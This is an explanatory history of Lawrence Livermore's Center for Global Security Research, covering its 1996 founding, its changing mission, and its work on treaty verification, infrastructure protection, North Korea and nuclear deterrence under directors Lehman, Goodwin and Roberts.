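# The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore: history, mission and directors since 1996

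## What is the Center, and why did a nuclear weapons laboratory create it in 1996?

The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR, or simply the Center) is a small policy research center inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federally funded laboratory in California that designs nuclear weapons. The Laboratory created it in 1996 to connect scientists and engineers with national security policymakers, according to the Center's *About* page. Its directors have included Ronald Lehman, a former arms control negotiator, and Bruce Goodwin, a senior Laboratory manager. Brad Roberts took over after Goodwin had led the Center for two years, according to the Laboratory's announcement, *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank*.

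The Center now concentrates on deterrence, assurance and strategic stability. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing an adversary that it would fail or do the adversary more harm than good. Assurance means convincing allies that American promises to defend them are credible. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms, though specialists dispute the exact definition. The Polaris missile, which went to sea on US submarines in 1960 with Livermore warheads, is an example of how deterrence and stability are connected. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped found the Laboratory, argued that some Polaris missiles would survive any surprise attack, so the Soviet Union would never gain by attempting one. *Stockpile Stewardship and Beyond* (2002), an article in the Laboratory's magazine, Science & Technology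 Review, includes this passage from Teller's memoirs.

Dual-use technology, another term that recurs in the Center's work, has both civilian and military uses. Uranium is a clear example. Under a US-Russian project that Gabriele Rennie described in Science & Technology Review (2004), technicians diluted highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads until it could fuel commercial power reactors.

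### The Laboratory and its managers

The Laboratory opened on September 2, 1952, as a branch of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, with 123 staff and a projected first-year budget of $600,000. *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (Science & Technology Review, 1998), by Bart Hacker, the Laboratory's historian from 1992 to 1996, traces its origin to the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. Teller responded to the test by lobbying for a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos in New Mexico, which had built the first atomic bombs. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory, offered a former naval air station at Livermore. The first designs, in 1953 and 1954, fizzled, but by the end of the 1960s most of the warheads in the US strategic stockpile were Livermore designs.

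The federal government funded the Livermore laboratory, and a university managed it. The money came from the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975, when a short-lived successor replaced it, followed by the Department of Energy. Since 2000, a part of the department called the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has overseen the weapons laboratories. The NNSA runs the program that keeps US warheads reliable without explosive testing, and it draws on Livermore's experts for advice on verifying treaties. The laboratory's description of its own work still puts care of the stockpile first, ahead of research on terrorism, energy and climate (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2020).

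When the Center was created in 1996, the University of California managed the Laboratory alone, and the Laboratory answered directly to the Department of Energy. Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC took over management on October 1, 2007. Its partners were the university, Bechtel, Babcock and Wilcox, URS and Battelle, with the Texas A&M University System as an affiliate. The date and the list of partners come from The Washington Times' *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, a topic page with text from Wikipedia. The Laboratory also names the company as its manager, under contract to the Department of Energy and NNSA.

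### After the Cold War

In the June 1998 issue of Science & Technology Review, *Countering the Bioweapons Threat*, Laboratory associate directors Anthony Carrano and Wayne Shotts wrote that ten years earlier, virtually all of the Laboratory's energy and talent had gone into countering the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Then the Soviet Union collapsed. The Laboratory's budget had passed $1 billion in fiscal year 1991, and its workforce had been around 8,000. According to Hacker, both had fallen significantly when Bruce Tarter became director in April 1994.

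US nuclear testing stopped in 1992. Congress attached a moratorium to a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. Hacker credited Congress with the moratorium, while the magazine's 2002 article credited Bush.

This removed the final check on the weapons designers' work. Michael Anastasio, then the Laboratory's director, recalled in the 2002 article that in the early decades they ran tens of test explosions before a weapon entered the stockpile. By 1980 they needed only one to three. Now they had no tests and no new designs. He said that for the designers' successors, the question had changed from whether a weapon would work to when an aging one would fail.

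President Clinton announced the replacement for nuclear testing, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, in 1995. It combines data from past tests with nonnuclear experiments, inspections of warheads withdrawn from service, and computer simulation. The physicist George Miller, who represented Livermore in planning the program, estimated that simulating even the physics scientists already understood would take 100 trillion operations per second, nearly a hundred times the computer industry's top speed in 1994.

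The end of nuclear testing also tied weapons physics more closely to politics. Under the annual review that Science & Technology Review described in 2002, the three laboratory directors, the head of US Strategic Command and the Nuclear Weapons Council send formal evaluations of the stockpile to the secretaries of Defense and Energy. The president uses them to determine whether the weapons would work or the country must test again. A designer's confidence in a computer model therefore bears on a decision that has consequences for arms control and for every other nuclear power. To make that decision well, the designer and the president each need some understanding of the other's problem.

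Meanwhile, the threats had multiplied. Carrano and Shotts ranked the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as the most urgent danger, and counted more than 50 countries that supplied such weapons or their ingredients, sought them, or served as a conduit. In 1992 the Laboratory had already formed a new directorate for Nonproliferation, Arms Control, and International Security. Much of this work depended on inspections, border controls and the consent of foreign governments, and a better warhead would not help with any of it.

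### A worked case: verifying a treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows why technical and political knowledge must be combined. American and Soviet negotiators concluded it in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The US Senate did not approve ratification until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on a strict protocol for checking compliance.

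Nobody can measure an explosion's yield exactly, so it can be hard to tell whether a test stayed within the limit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a measuring method can err by 30 percent in either direction. A lawful test of 140 kilotons might then register as 182, and an unlawful one of 180 might register as 126. Physicists can work out how large the error is and how to reduce it, but deciding how much remaining doubt a government should accept, or whether a small violation would matter enough to justify accusing the other side, requires judgments about military risk and diplomacy. An official who makes those judgments without knowing the size of the error may demand more certainty than any instrument can provide, or accuse a country that has complied.

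The choice of instrument was also political. Los Alamos had developed a technique called CORRTEX, using ideas that originated at Livermore, to calculate an explosion's yield from the measured speed of its shock wave. Inspectors have to take these measurements at the test site, so each superpower had to decide whether to admit the other's scientists to one of its most sensitive places.

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists watched Americans prepare an underground explosion in Nevada and took their own measurements when it went off on August 17. On September 14 the Americans did the same at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Rennie called such US-Soviet collaboration unprecedented. Ten years later the Center took up the treaty as a case study, led by Eileen Vergino, a Livermore seismologist who had given technical support to the US delegates in Geneva.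 Measurements alone can't define "adequate and effective" verification, and Lehman wanted to trace how American thinking about it had changed.

The problem is harder when counting warheads. Radiation measurements can confirm that an object is a warhead, but they can also reveal its design, which is among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. Rennie described two Livermore systems meant to avoid this. One compares the object's radiation signature with a known standard for a weapon of the same type. The other checks only whether the object has one or more attributes of a nuclear weapon. Both protect the design but still require diplomacy, because the parties need a reference object that each side trusts to be genuine for the first system and must agree on which attributes count for the second.

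### The founding

Bob Andrews has the best claim to be the Center's founder. He headed the Laboratory's arms control directorate and led the effort to create the Center, Arnie Heller reported in the June 1998 issue of Science & Technology Review. At the inauguration, Andrews said the Laboratory created the Center because, although it had long supplied technology to US and international agencies, it had "not been as well connected to the policy community as we might." He added that even the cleverest technology needs to be judged within the overall policy framework, including the options it may or may not open up.

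Heller does not say in the article whether Tarter, the Laboratory's director at the time, actively backed the idea or only approved it. By 1998 Lehman reported to Tarter personally, even though the Center belonged to the arms control directorate, which suggests that the Center had some standing. The Center's inaugural conference was about how technology could contribute to international peace operations, and it brought United Nations field commanders to Livermore from around the world.

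This account comes from the Laboratory's own magazine, which published it two years later. When it created the Center, the Laboratory had just lost staff, money and its main adversary, so it had other reasons to seek political support in Washington, which Andrews did not mention. The remark about poor connections is consistent with both the stated motive and this one, and both may have applied.

An earlier attempt to join weapons science to the study of policy was the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). IGCC dates its origin to 1981, when the university's contract to manage Livermore and Los Alamos came up for review and faculty argued over the link with nuclear weapons. The governor and the university's president agreed that the university should consider a unit to study peace and security alongside the laboratories' work. Herbert York, who had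 also been Livermore's first director, became the institute's first director in 1983. IGCC grew out of campus unease about the laboratories, whereas the Center began inside one of them.

Livermore also had an even closer precedent, the Center for Security and Technology Studies, which was publishing in 1993. Heller did not mention it in describing the new Center's origins, and it is unclear whether the new Center replaced it. The similar names and the short interval make a connection plausible but do not prove one.

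### What the Center was for

The oldest mission statement found so far dates from August 1997 and appears at the front of a Livermore physicist's report on clearing landmines, *Landmine Policy in the Near-Term* (Eimerl, 1997). It sets the Center four objectives. The first was to give the United States and international agencies detailed analysis of the technical options for controlling and reducing the threat from weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons. Another was to bring together the Laboratory's own studies of arms control and nonproliferation, which the statement calls "multidisciplinary and diverse." This wording suggests that the studies were scattered and that the Center had work to do inside the Laboratory as well as in Washington. The other two objectives were outreach to universities, industry, governments and international organizations, and a forum where people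 from these groups could train and argue.

In the 1997 wording, the Center would bridge the gap between the two communities by evaluating how technology could improve international security, so the scientists would do most of the explaining. A year later, Don Prosnitz, the arms control directorate's chief scientist, described a more mutual exchange to Heller. He wanted technologists in policy forums so that they would understand how policy affects what they build, and policymakers among technologists so that they would understand what technology cannot do.

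That became the official position of the Center for Global Security Research, whose *About CGSR* page states that successful security policy requires policymakers and technologists each to understand "the needs, capabilities, and constraints of the other." The page carries a 2006 copyright notice, but part of the text must be later because it names the company that took over the Laboratory in 2007. The test ban case supports this view of security policy. The diplomats needed to know how far they could trust a yield measurement, and the physicists needed to know that using their preferred method would require Soviet permission.

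The same page describes the Center as a source of independent research and as an "outreach effort" of the Laboratory. These descriptions are in tension. The Center's main asset was its access to people with inside knowledge of nuclear weapons, and the Laboratory, which employed them, had a large stake in government decisions about those weapons.

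## What did the Center do under Ronald Lehman and Bruce Goodwin?

Ronald Lehman led the Center for most of its first two decades. He came from a policy background and had been the chief US negotiator of START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty with the Soviet Union. In *The Negotiator Files*, an interview series from the Washington research institute CSIS, he described American efforts to limit fast-flying Soviet missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive in about half an hour or less, while bombers take hours, so a government that fears a missile attack has far less time to think. He also described the bargaining over verification, which he took up again at the Center.

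Ronald Lehman directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from May 12, 1989 to January 20, 1993, according to the State Department's *Ronald Frank Lehman II*. In those years governments concluded START I, START II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. He joined the Laboratory in 1993. That July he contributed a paper to a volume from the Center for Security and Technology Studies, Livermore's earlier, similarly named center, so the two centers had at least one author in common.

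### Dating the directorships

Lehman directed the Center from 1996 until Goodwin took over on May 1, according to *Lawrence Livermore announces new strategic national security assignments*, a Laboratory announcement reprinted in the trade magazine Lab Manager. The announcement doesn't give the year of the change, but it must be 2013, because Goodwin left the nuclear weapons program that year and had led the Center for two years when Brad Roberts arrived in late April 2015.

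Ronald Lehman was director for 16 years, according to his official Defense Science Board biography. If that means 16 completed years, he started between May and December 1996.

Lehman was director by October 1997, when he signed a workshop report in that role. He is the earliest director named in any account, but no account gives the month when the Center opened or when he took charge, so it is unclear who ran it in its first months. Bob Andrews, who led the effort to create the Center, might have run it briefly, but there is no evidence that he did.

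### A wide agenda

The Center for Global Security Research lists early reports on landmines, Biological Weapons Convention inspections, the spread of submarines, and how to investigate a suspicious disease outbreak in a country that refuses to help. Energy was another theme, and Robert Schock, who had run energy programs at the Laboratory, co-chaired the organizing committee for a June 1999 workshop on nuclear power systems that would be harder to misuse for weapons.

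One of the Center's first publications, *Environmental Threats and National Security*, had little to do with weapons. It contained the proceedings of a workshop in Monterey, California, and came out in December 1996. Lehman contributed a paper titled "Learning from the Arms Control Experience." Environmental agreements, like arms control agreements, depend on governments measuring and reporting things they might prefer to hide. The environment does not appear in the four objectives that the Center set out in August 1997, so Lehman and his colleagues were interpreting their mission broadly from the start.

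### Attacks on infrastructure

In July 1996 President Clinton created a commission to protect essential systems such as telecommunications, electricity, banking and water. Saboteurs had always been able to bomb these systems, but now a foreign state, a terrorist or a thief could also reach them through a computer. Private companies owned most of them, so the government could not protect them alone.

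The Center and Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) held three workshops on protecting critical national infrastructure. According to CISAC, the first, in March 1997, brought members of the commission together with the information technology industry and security specialists from companies and the national laboratories. The second took place that July, and *Workshop on Protecting and Assuring Critical National Infrastructure* (Soo Hoo, Malpass and colleagues, 1997) records its conclusions on economics, law and technical tools.

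On economics, the participants started from the view that the government should intervene only where it could show that the market had failed. They thought it had failed in two ways, because companies were sharing too little information and investing too little in security research. The government could help with the first by spreading warnings and by reviewing the antitrust rules, which made some companies nervous about sharing information with competitors. It could help with the second by paying for research.

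Insurance was another possibility, but insurers did not understand the risks well enough. Insured companies might also become careless (moral hazard), or the companies most likely to be attacked might be the main buyers (adverse selection). The participants pointed to the Year 2000 computer bug policies then on sale, which insurers offered only to companies that had taken certain precautions and passed an independent check.

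The participants expected less from international law. They thought governments would cooperate only on systems they shared, such as global communications and finance, and only if each of them gained. One country's power grid would probably not qualify, even if it was attacked from abroad. Agreement would take a long time, but they thought the threat was still at an early enough stage to allow for that.

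Participants also disagreed about computer modeling. Many wanted a national collection of infrastructure models and a testbed for simulations, but some doubted that useful tools would arrive in time. Simulation was one of the Laboratory's great strengths, so the Laboratory stood to benefit from such projects.

The third workshop met at Livermore on February 26 and 27, 1998, to review the commission's final report and suggest how to carry it out. Attorney General Janet Reno spoke at the Laboratory on the second day. She announced a new National Infrastructure Protection Center at the FBI and said that attacks on infrastructure were "not hypothetical" (Reno, 1998, *Conference on Critical Infrastructure Protection*). The transcript does not mention the Center for Global Security Research, but this was almost certainly the same meeting because the place, date and subject match.

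In May 1998 the White House issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, which divided responsibility for protecting infrastructure among federal agencies. Issues in Science and Technology's *Critical Infrastructure* traces the directive to the commission's recommendations. How much the workshops contributed is hard to judge. Robert Marsh, who spoke for the commission at the July workshop, said that its members had met with more than 5,500 people and organizations. The Center had clearly reached the people making the policy, but there is no sign that it changed their minds on any particular point.

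### Nuclear policy and North Korea

The Center also worked on nuclear weapons policy, which was central to the Laboratory's work. In 1998 Lehman and Robert Joseph edited *U.S. Nuclear Policy in the 21st Century*, the book-length report of a panel led by the National Defense University's Center for Counterproliferation Research. The panel examined long-term strategy and the nuclear forces it would require. *The Submarine Review* published a summary with a commentary by Bill Norris, a retired submariner at Sandia National Laboratories.

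The Center's best-documented study from these years is about North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, the United States and its allies promised North Korea two large nuclear power reactors. In exchange, North Korea would declare how much nuclear weapons material it had produced, freeze and later dismantle the facilities that made it, and remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, suggested that Stanford and the Center study whether anyone could verify that North Korea was keeping these commitments. Michael May, a Stanford professor and former director of the Laboratory, led the ten authors, six of whom came from Livermore.

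*Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001) treated the promised reactors and North Korea's past activities as separate problems. The reactors were the easier problem. Their fresh fuel would be useless for weapons, but running them would produce plutonium in the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, monitors such fuel with measurements, accounting records, cameras and seals. Its standard goal was to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium within three months. The authors thought that with remote monitoring and inspectors ready to travel at once, it might detect the loss of a single fuel pin, which holds a few tens of grams. They could find no credible way to divert the material secretly if the equipment worked and North Korea cooperated.

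North Korea's past production was harder to establish. The authors' rule of thumb is that a reactor makes about half a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. The working reactor at Yongbyon produced 20 megawatts, so it could make about 10 grams a day, or some 3.7 kilograms in a year without interruptions. They judged that to be enough for roughly one bomb. North Korea had declared that it had separated less than 100 grams, or ten days' production, from its spent fuel. There was strong evidence that it had separated more, and its declaration omitted at least one waste site. With full cooperation, the IAEA would need two to four years to check the declaration, and even then it could only estimate the total.

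The paper then concluded that the consequences of North Korean stalling would depend on when it happened. The allies would not deliver the reactors' key nuclear components until the IAEA had declared the country in compliance. Obstruction before that point would delay the project and might let some evidence decay, but it would give North Korea no new source of plutonium. Once a reactor was running, obstruction would be far more dangerous, because the first load of spent fuel would contain enough plutonium for 10 to 20 bombs. No safeguard could stop a government from expelling the inspectors and keeping the fuel, so the paper recommended shipping the spent fuel out of the country as soon as practicable.

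They concluded that the IAEA could satisfactorily verify most of the agreement if it had more resources and North Korea opened its entire nuclear program, past and present. That conclusion depended mostly on the second condition. North Korea had been refusing access to suspect sites since 1993, and that refusal was a large part of the problem.

Lehman's introduction is more cautious. He wrote that verification was a means, not an end, and that closing Yongbyon would not be enough if North Korea found another route to nuclear material or weapons. He also worried that the country might be getting help from abroad.

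The agreement broke down the following year over another route to a bomb. American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was acquiring the means to enrich uranium, which can fuel a bomb without plutonium. 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018) quotes John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, who called this intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework." Full-scale verification had not begun, so nobody tested the study's main conclusion. Lehman's warning held up well. Bolton's wish to end the agreement also mattered, and better instruments would not have changed it.

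May and his coauthors took no position on whether the agreement was a good idea, and they stated that their report did not represent the views of the Laboratory or the government. Assessing only technical feasibility was one way for a center inside a weapons laboratory to work on a disputed policy.

### Thinking about the future

The Center also ran Futures Projects. The 2001 project produced *Whither Deterrence?*, a final report dated May 2002. The 2002 project covered science and technology for national security over the following 50 years. Another early report was *After Globalization: Future Security in a Technology Rich World*.

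Lehman's introduction to the North Korea study helps explain why he connected globalization with security. Analysts had long concentrated on what North Korea could build by itself, he wrote, but the breakup of the Soviet Union had loosened controls on nuclear material and illicit markets had emerged among hostile states, so a government might now buy what it could not make. In 2005 and 2006, Lehman and his colleague Eileen Vergino gave talks in England on "WMD latency." This was a forerunner of the Center's work on strategic latency, the potential for available technologies to be used in ways that shift military or political power.

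Under Lehman, deterrence was still only one of several subjects at the Center for Global Security Research. An archived description from that time lists the future role of nuclear deterrence alongside missile proliferation, terrorism, infrastructure, high-performance computing, globalization and safer nuclear technologies.

### Scientists abroad

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their job security, and American officials feared that some would sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, an intergovernmental organization, gave these scientists grants for civilian research. Lehman chaired its governing board for the State Department, and he already held that post when he stepped down as director of the Center for Global Security Research in 2013.

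Vergino, the seismologist who had led the Center's study of the test ban treaty, represented the Laboratory as science adviser on the International Science and Technology Center and its counterpart in Ukraine, according to the Center for Global Security Research. She coordinated the Laboratory's scientific reviews of proposed projects, recommended to the State Department which ones to fund, and worked with officials from the European Union, Japan, Korea, Norway and Canada.

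According to NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*, these programs gave some scientists crucial temporary support, but none was designed to create lasting civilian jobs in the closed cities where they lived. The US Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to create those jobs. One of the cities was Snezhinsk, in the Urals, a natural counterpart to Livermore because it is home to one of Russia's two main weapons design institutes. Lehman co-chaired the working group for Snezhinsk, and Vergino was responsible for community development there. She also helped make Snezhinsk and Livermore sister cities.

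Her work later extended beyond Russia. In Baku in 2005, she presented a network for sharing earthquake data in the Caucasus as a model for cooperation. She spoke in London the next year about engagement with Libya, and in 2007 she gave a paper in Beijing on the American experience of redirecting weapons scientists. Lehman co-chaired a National Academy of Sciences study, published in 2009, on expanding the US programs that had begun in the former Soviet Union.

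Much of this was government work by people who also worked at the Center, so it would be wrong to credit the Center with the programs themselves. But the Center gained influence through this arrangement because its staff knew the science and the State Department needed people who could tell a serious research proposal from a weak one.

### Goodwin's two years

Bruce Goodwin, by contrast, was a weapons physicist. He had worked at Los Alamos before moving to Livermore in 1985, and he was the design physicist on five nuclear tests. He ran Livermore's nuclear weapons program from 2001 to 2013, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Bruce Goodwin*.

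Testing had ended by then, and Goodwin helped develop Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties, a way of judging weapons without testing them. Designers estimate how far a weapon's performance exceeds the minimum it needs to work, then compare that margin with the uncertainty in their estimate. If the margin is comfortably larger, they can vouch for the weapon. Goodwin also won the Department of Energy's E. O. Lawrence Award for showing that plutonium behaves differently than scientists had thought.

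When Goodwin took over the Center in May 2013, he was also associate director at large for National Security Policy and Research, overseeing the Laboratory's National Security Office and taking on special assignments for senior management. Parney Albright, the Laboratory's director, said that Goodwin would lead "a proactive and revitalized effort" in policy engagement. Lehman stayed on as counselor to the director, and in 2014 the Center published a book on strategic latency that he had edited with Zachary Davis and Michael Nacht.

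The Center's seminar list is the best record of its activity under Goodwin, but it dates events only by year, so some of the 2013 talks probably took place under Lehman. The speakers that year held different views on nuclear weapons. George Perkovich asked why the world should not try moving toward zero nuclear weapons, Matthew Kroenig spoke about nuclear superiority in crises, and Lehman's former coeditor Robert Joseph discussed minimum deterrence and missile defense. Other talks dealt with China, Pakistan, Russia under Putin and distrust among jihadists on internet forums.

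In 2014, Goodwin's only full calendar year in charge, about two thirds of the entries on the Center's list of visiting speakers were about nuclear weapons, deterrence or missile defense. Roberts came to speak on new challenges to strategic stability. The Center's public program was therefore leaning toward deterrence before Roberts took charge, although a list of speakers is weaker evidence than a list of studies would be.

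Goodwin gave two of the talks. His 2014 talk was about combining additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, with high-performance computing, which he considered a potentially disruptive technology. He returned to its risks for nuclear security in a 2019 paper for the Center.

In 2015, the Center for Global Security Research held several talks in a series called the Nuclear Crossroads Initiative, on subjects such as the Iran negotiations and the nuclear strategies of regional powers. It advertised some of them as open to the Laboratory so that scientists there could hear policy specialists. The series continued after Roberts took over in late April, and Goodwin remained associate director at large.

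## How has the Center changed under Brad Roberts since 2015?

Before he came to Livermore, Brad Roberts was the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear and missile defense policy from 2009 to 2013, with the rank of deputy assistant secretary. He was policy director of the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Obama administration set out what US nuclear weapons were for and which ones it would keep. He told Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the work included leading NATO's review of its deterrence posture and setting up comparable arrangements with Japan and South Korea.

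He then spent 15 months at Stanford, where he wrote *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2015). He argues in the book that other nuclear powers were not ready to follow the United States in cutting their arsenals, so further unilateral American cuts would weaken stability more than strengthen it.

Brad Roberts arrived at the Center in late April 2015, according to the Laboratory's announcement. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Brad Roberts, Ph.D* (2021) gives the date as September 2015, but April must be right because the announcement quotes him after three months in the job and describes his book as due out that fall. He was still director in July 2026, when he spoke at a training course, according to the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026).

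Roberts said he took the job "to rebuild the bridge between the technical and policy worlds" and to prompt a national discussion of nuclear weapons and deterrence. The Laboratory had created the Center for the first purpose. The word "rebuild" suggests that he thought the connection had weakened, and he did believe that the national laboratories had become less able to provide useful technology since the Cold War. The second aim was narrower than anything in the Center's original mission because it singled out one subject.

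He also hoped that Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia would bring policymakers "a coherent technical message." Livermore and Los Alamos have cooperated on some work. In 2023 he edited a paper on the nuclear weapons complex with William Tobey, who directs a similar center at Los Alamos. *Continuity and Change in U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Hoell, Wesson and colleagues, 2025) records that the two laboratories also sponsor a yearly symposium on strategic weapons, which met for the 19th time in May 2025. If it has met every year, it began in 2007, well before Roberts arrived.

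### The present mission

The Center for Global Security Research now has five objectives. It studies how a conflict that could involve nuclear weapons might unfold, and how the United States could achieve its aims in such a conflict. It also studies long-term strategic competition, looking for ideas that would improve the position of the United States and its allies. It studies whether technology can help with new security problems, tries to encourage wider thinking about deterrence, assurance and strategic stability, and helps train new experts.

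The Center for Global Security Research's *Thrust Areas* lists five areas of research: major power rivalry, new regional challengers, integrated strategic deterrence, long-term competitive strategies, and cooperative measures to reduce nuclear dangers. Integrated deterrence means combining nuclear weapons with other tools, such as conventional missiles and cyber operations, to discourage an attack.

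Roberts kept the link between scientists and policymakers and added a focus on conflict and competition between states. Arms control remains under the heading of cooperative measures. Under Lehman, the Center's statement of purpose named peacekeeping alongside defense, arms control and nonproliferation. The objectives no longer include peacekeeping, and neither terrorism nor infrastructure protection has its own research area.

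Some older subjects came back in a different form. The Center's early energy reports had titles such as *The Insurance Value of Energy R&D*. In 2023 it published Asmeret Asghedom's study of the energy transition "through the lens of great power competition," and a 2024 paper by Olivia Licata looked at Latin American lithium as a way to reduce supply risks. Both appear on the reading list in the Center for Global Security Research's *How do US rivals compete with the US for strategic advantage?*

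Roberts deserves only part of the credit for this change. The speaker program had already leaned toward deterrence under Goodwin, and the government the Center advises was moving in the same direction, though somewhat later. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the Trump administration put great power competition at the center of its national security strategy in 2017.

### How the Center works

All of the Center's work is unclassified, and the Center divides it into three parts. It listens to outside speakers. It helps the Laboratory's managers plan and helps national leaders develop and carry out policy. It also provides what it calls intellectual leadership, which covers workshops, commissioned research and publications.

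A typical workshop lasts two days and brings together people who seldom meet. *Nuclear Order and Global Disorder* (Baker, Bengs and colleagues, 2025) describes one from July 2025 with participants from the policy, military and technical communities. That December the Center held a "net assessment" of the strategic balance among the United States, Russia and China, comparing the rivals' strengths and weaknesses. Organizers circulate questions and a reading list, and a team then writes a public summary. Nine people, including Roberts, prepared the December summary, *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026).

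The Center is small. Its directory from about 2024 names 18 leaders and fellows, nine nonresident fellows and three administrators, plus postdoctoral researchers, visiting scientists and research associates (including interns). Some of these people probably work there part-time, so the list doesn't show the number of full-time staff. Lehman was still among the fellows. No budget figure for the Center was found. The Laboratory as a whole has about 9,000 employees and spends more than $3.25 billion a year.

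Many senior staff have worked in government. Michael Albertson, the deputy director, worked on deterrence, Russia and arms control in government for 16 years. John Warden, a senior deterrence analyst, directed strategic stability and arms control at the National Security Council. The nonresident fellows have included Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty with Russia for the Obama administration, and Christopher Ford, who ran nonproliferation policy at the State Department in the first Trump administration.

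### The Livermore Papers and theories of victory

In 2016 the Center began a series of monographs, the Livermore Papers on Global Security, to counter what Roberts calls "strategic atrophy." He means that American officials stopped thinking hard about war between major powers while the United States was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lewis Dunn wrote the first paper, on the US agenda for nuclear disarmament. Later authors wrote about Japan's security, limited nuclear war, competition with China and the legality of nuclear deterrence.

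The seventh, Roberts's *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020), is the fullest statement of his thinking as director. He started from a bipartisan commission's 2018 finding that the United States might lose a war against Russia or China. He thought the main cause was a shortage of ideas, because the country had plenty of weapons but, unlike its rivals, had not worked out how it would win.

A theory of victory, as Roberts uses the term, explains how one side's actions would lead the other to stop fighting on acceptable terms. "Red" stands for the adversaries and "Blue" for the United States and its allies, labels he borrowed from wargaming. Suppose, for illustration, that Russia wanted a border district of a small NATO member. The Red theory would run roughly as follows:

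1. Seize the district before American forces can arrive, and make the cost of retaking it look frightful.
2. If the United States decides to retake it anyway, frighten or divide the allies, so that it must fight alone or give up.
3. If the allies hold together, attack their territory and the American forces in or on their way to the region. In extreme cases this could include short-range nuclear weapons.
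4. If the invading army or the regime itself is in danger, carry out a limited strike on the American homeland.

At each stage Washington would have to choose between accepting a loss and making the war more dangerous. Roberts found that Russian and Chinese experts expected it to accept the loss, partly because they thought their countries cared more about the outcome. One senior Chinese contact told him that the American interests in such a war were a promise to an ally, its reputation with other allies and with adversaries, and its belief that it stands for the right thing. To Beijing these seemed remote compared with a threat to China's own territory and government. The experts also pointed to geography, since Russia and China could strike from their own territory, while an American strike on that territory in response would look like escalation. And they thought authoritarian governments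 could decide faster and ignore public opinion.

Roberts's account of Russia draws heavily on Dave Johnson's 2018 Livermore Paper on Russian long-range conventional missiles. Some Russian leaders call such missiles, along with cyber and space attacks, "pre-nuclear" options. Johnson found that Russian military writers assign short-range nuclear weapons to threaten "unacceptable" damage in a regional war and reserve "irreparable" damage for the strategic arsenal. According to Roberts, Russian experts also write of a "prescribed dosage" of damage, enough to make NATO stop but not enough to enrage it.

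His Blue theory is less complete, as he admits. It mainly aims to undermine Russian and Chinese leaders' confidence that escalation would benefit them, by reducing what they could gain from each step and increasing what they could lose and the risk they would run. He did not think the United States had to be able to win at every level of escalation, and he regarded all-out nuclear war as unwinnable. He also considered the problem of a second war. If American forces were tied down in Asia, for example, Europe would have to rely more on its own armies and on a credible American nuclear threat. *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, published in War on the Rocks, presented a shorter version of the argument to a wider audience.

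Roberts knew of no official Russian or Chinese document that sets out the Red theory in one place. He assembled it from military journals, Chinese teaching materials and years of unofficial talks, so he may have made the theory neater than it is in those sources. The most disputed point is whether Russia plans to use nuclear weapons early to frighten NATO into stopping. Roberts concluded that Russia has the weapons, doctrine and exercises for limited nuclear use, but that nobody can know in advance whether or when it would use them.

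Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly tested the Red theory. Russia tried for a quick victory and used nuclear threats to deter outsiders, much as the theory would predict. It failed to win quickly and, contrary to the theory's assumption, the allies did not split, though fear of escalation affected which weapons they sent. But Ukraine was not a treaty ally, and American troops never fought, so the theory's later stages remain untested.

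Roberts's strategy for the "gray zone," the contest below the level of open war, has a weak point. He wants Moscow and Beijing to accept the existing international order, which requires them to believe American assurances that their interests will be respected. But he also lists outlasting both regimes as part of the same strategy, which gives them good reason to doubt those assurances.

### Sustaining the Nuclear Peace

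Roberts had a chance to turn these ideas into recommendations when he and Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute chaired a bipartisan study group. The group began meeting in late 2023, and its unanimous report, the United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), is dated February 2025. Publication was delayed because the government was then trying to shut down the Institute of Peace. The members released the report themselves that August (Ford, *U.S. Institute of Peace Senior Study Group on Strategic Stability*, 2025), and the Center put it on its website. In October Roberts discussed it at a public event for Hudson Institute's *Sustaining Nuclear Peace* (2025).

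Much of the argument depends on the group's definition of strategic stability, which is broader than the older one about incentives to strike first or engage in an arms race. The group considers a relationship between rivals that could destroy each other stable if neither sees a compelling need, or a workable opportunity, to use force against the other's vital interests. An American buildup that could reduce stability under the older definition by setting off an arms race can therefore increase it under the group's, if it closes off an opportunity that Russia or China might otherwise take.

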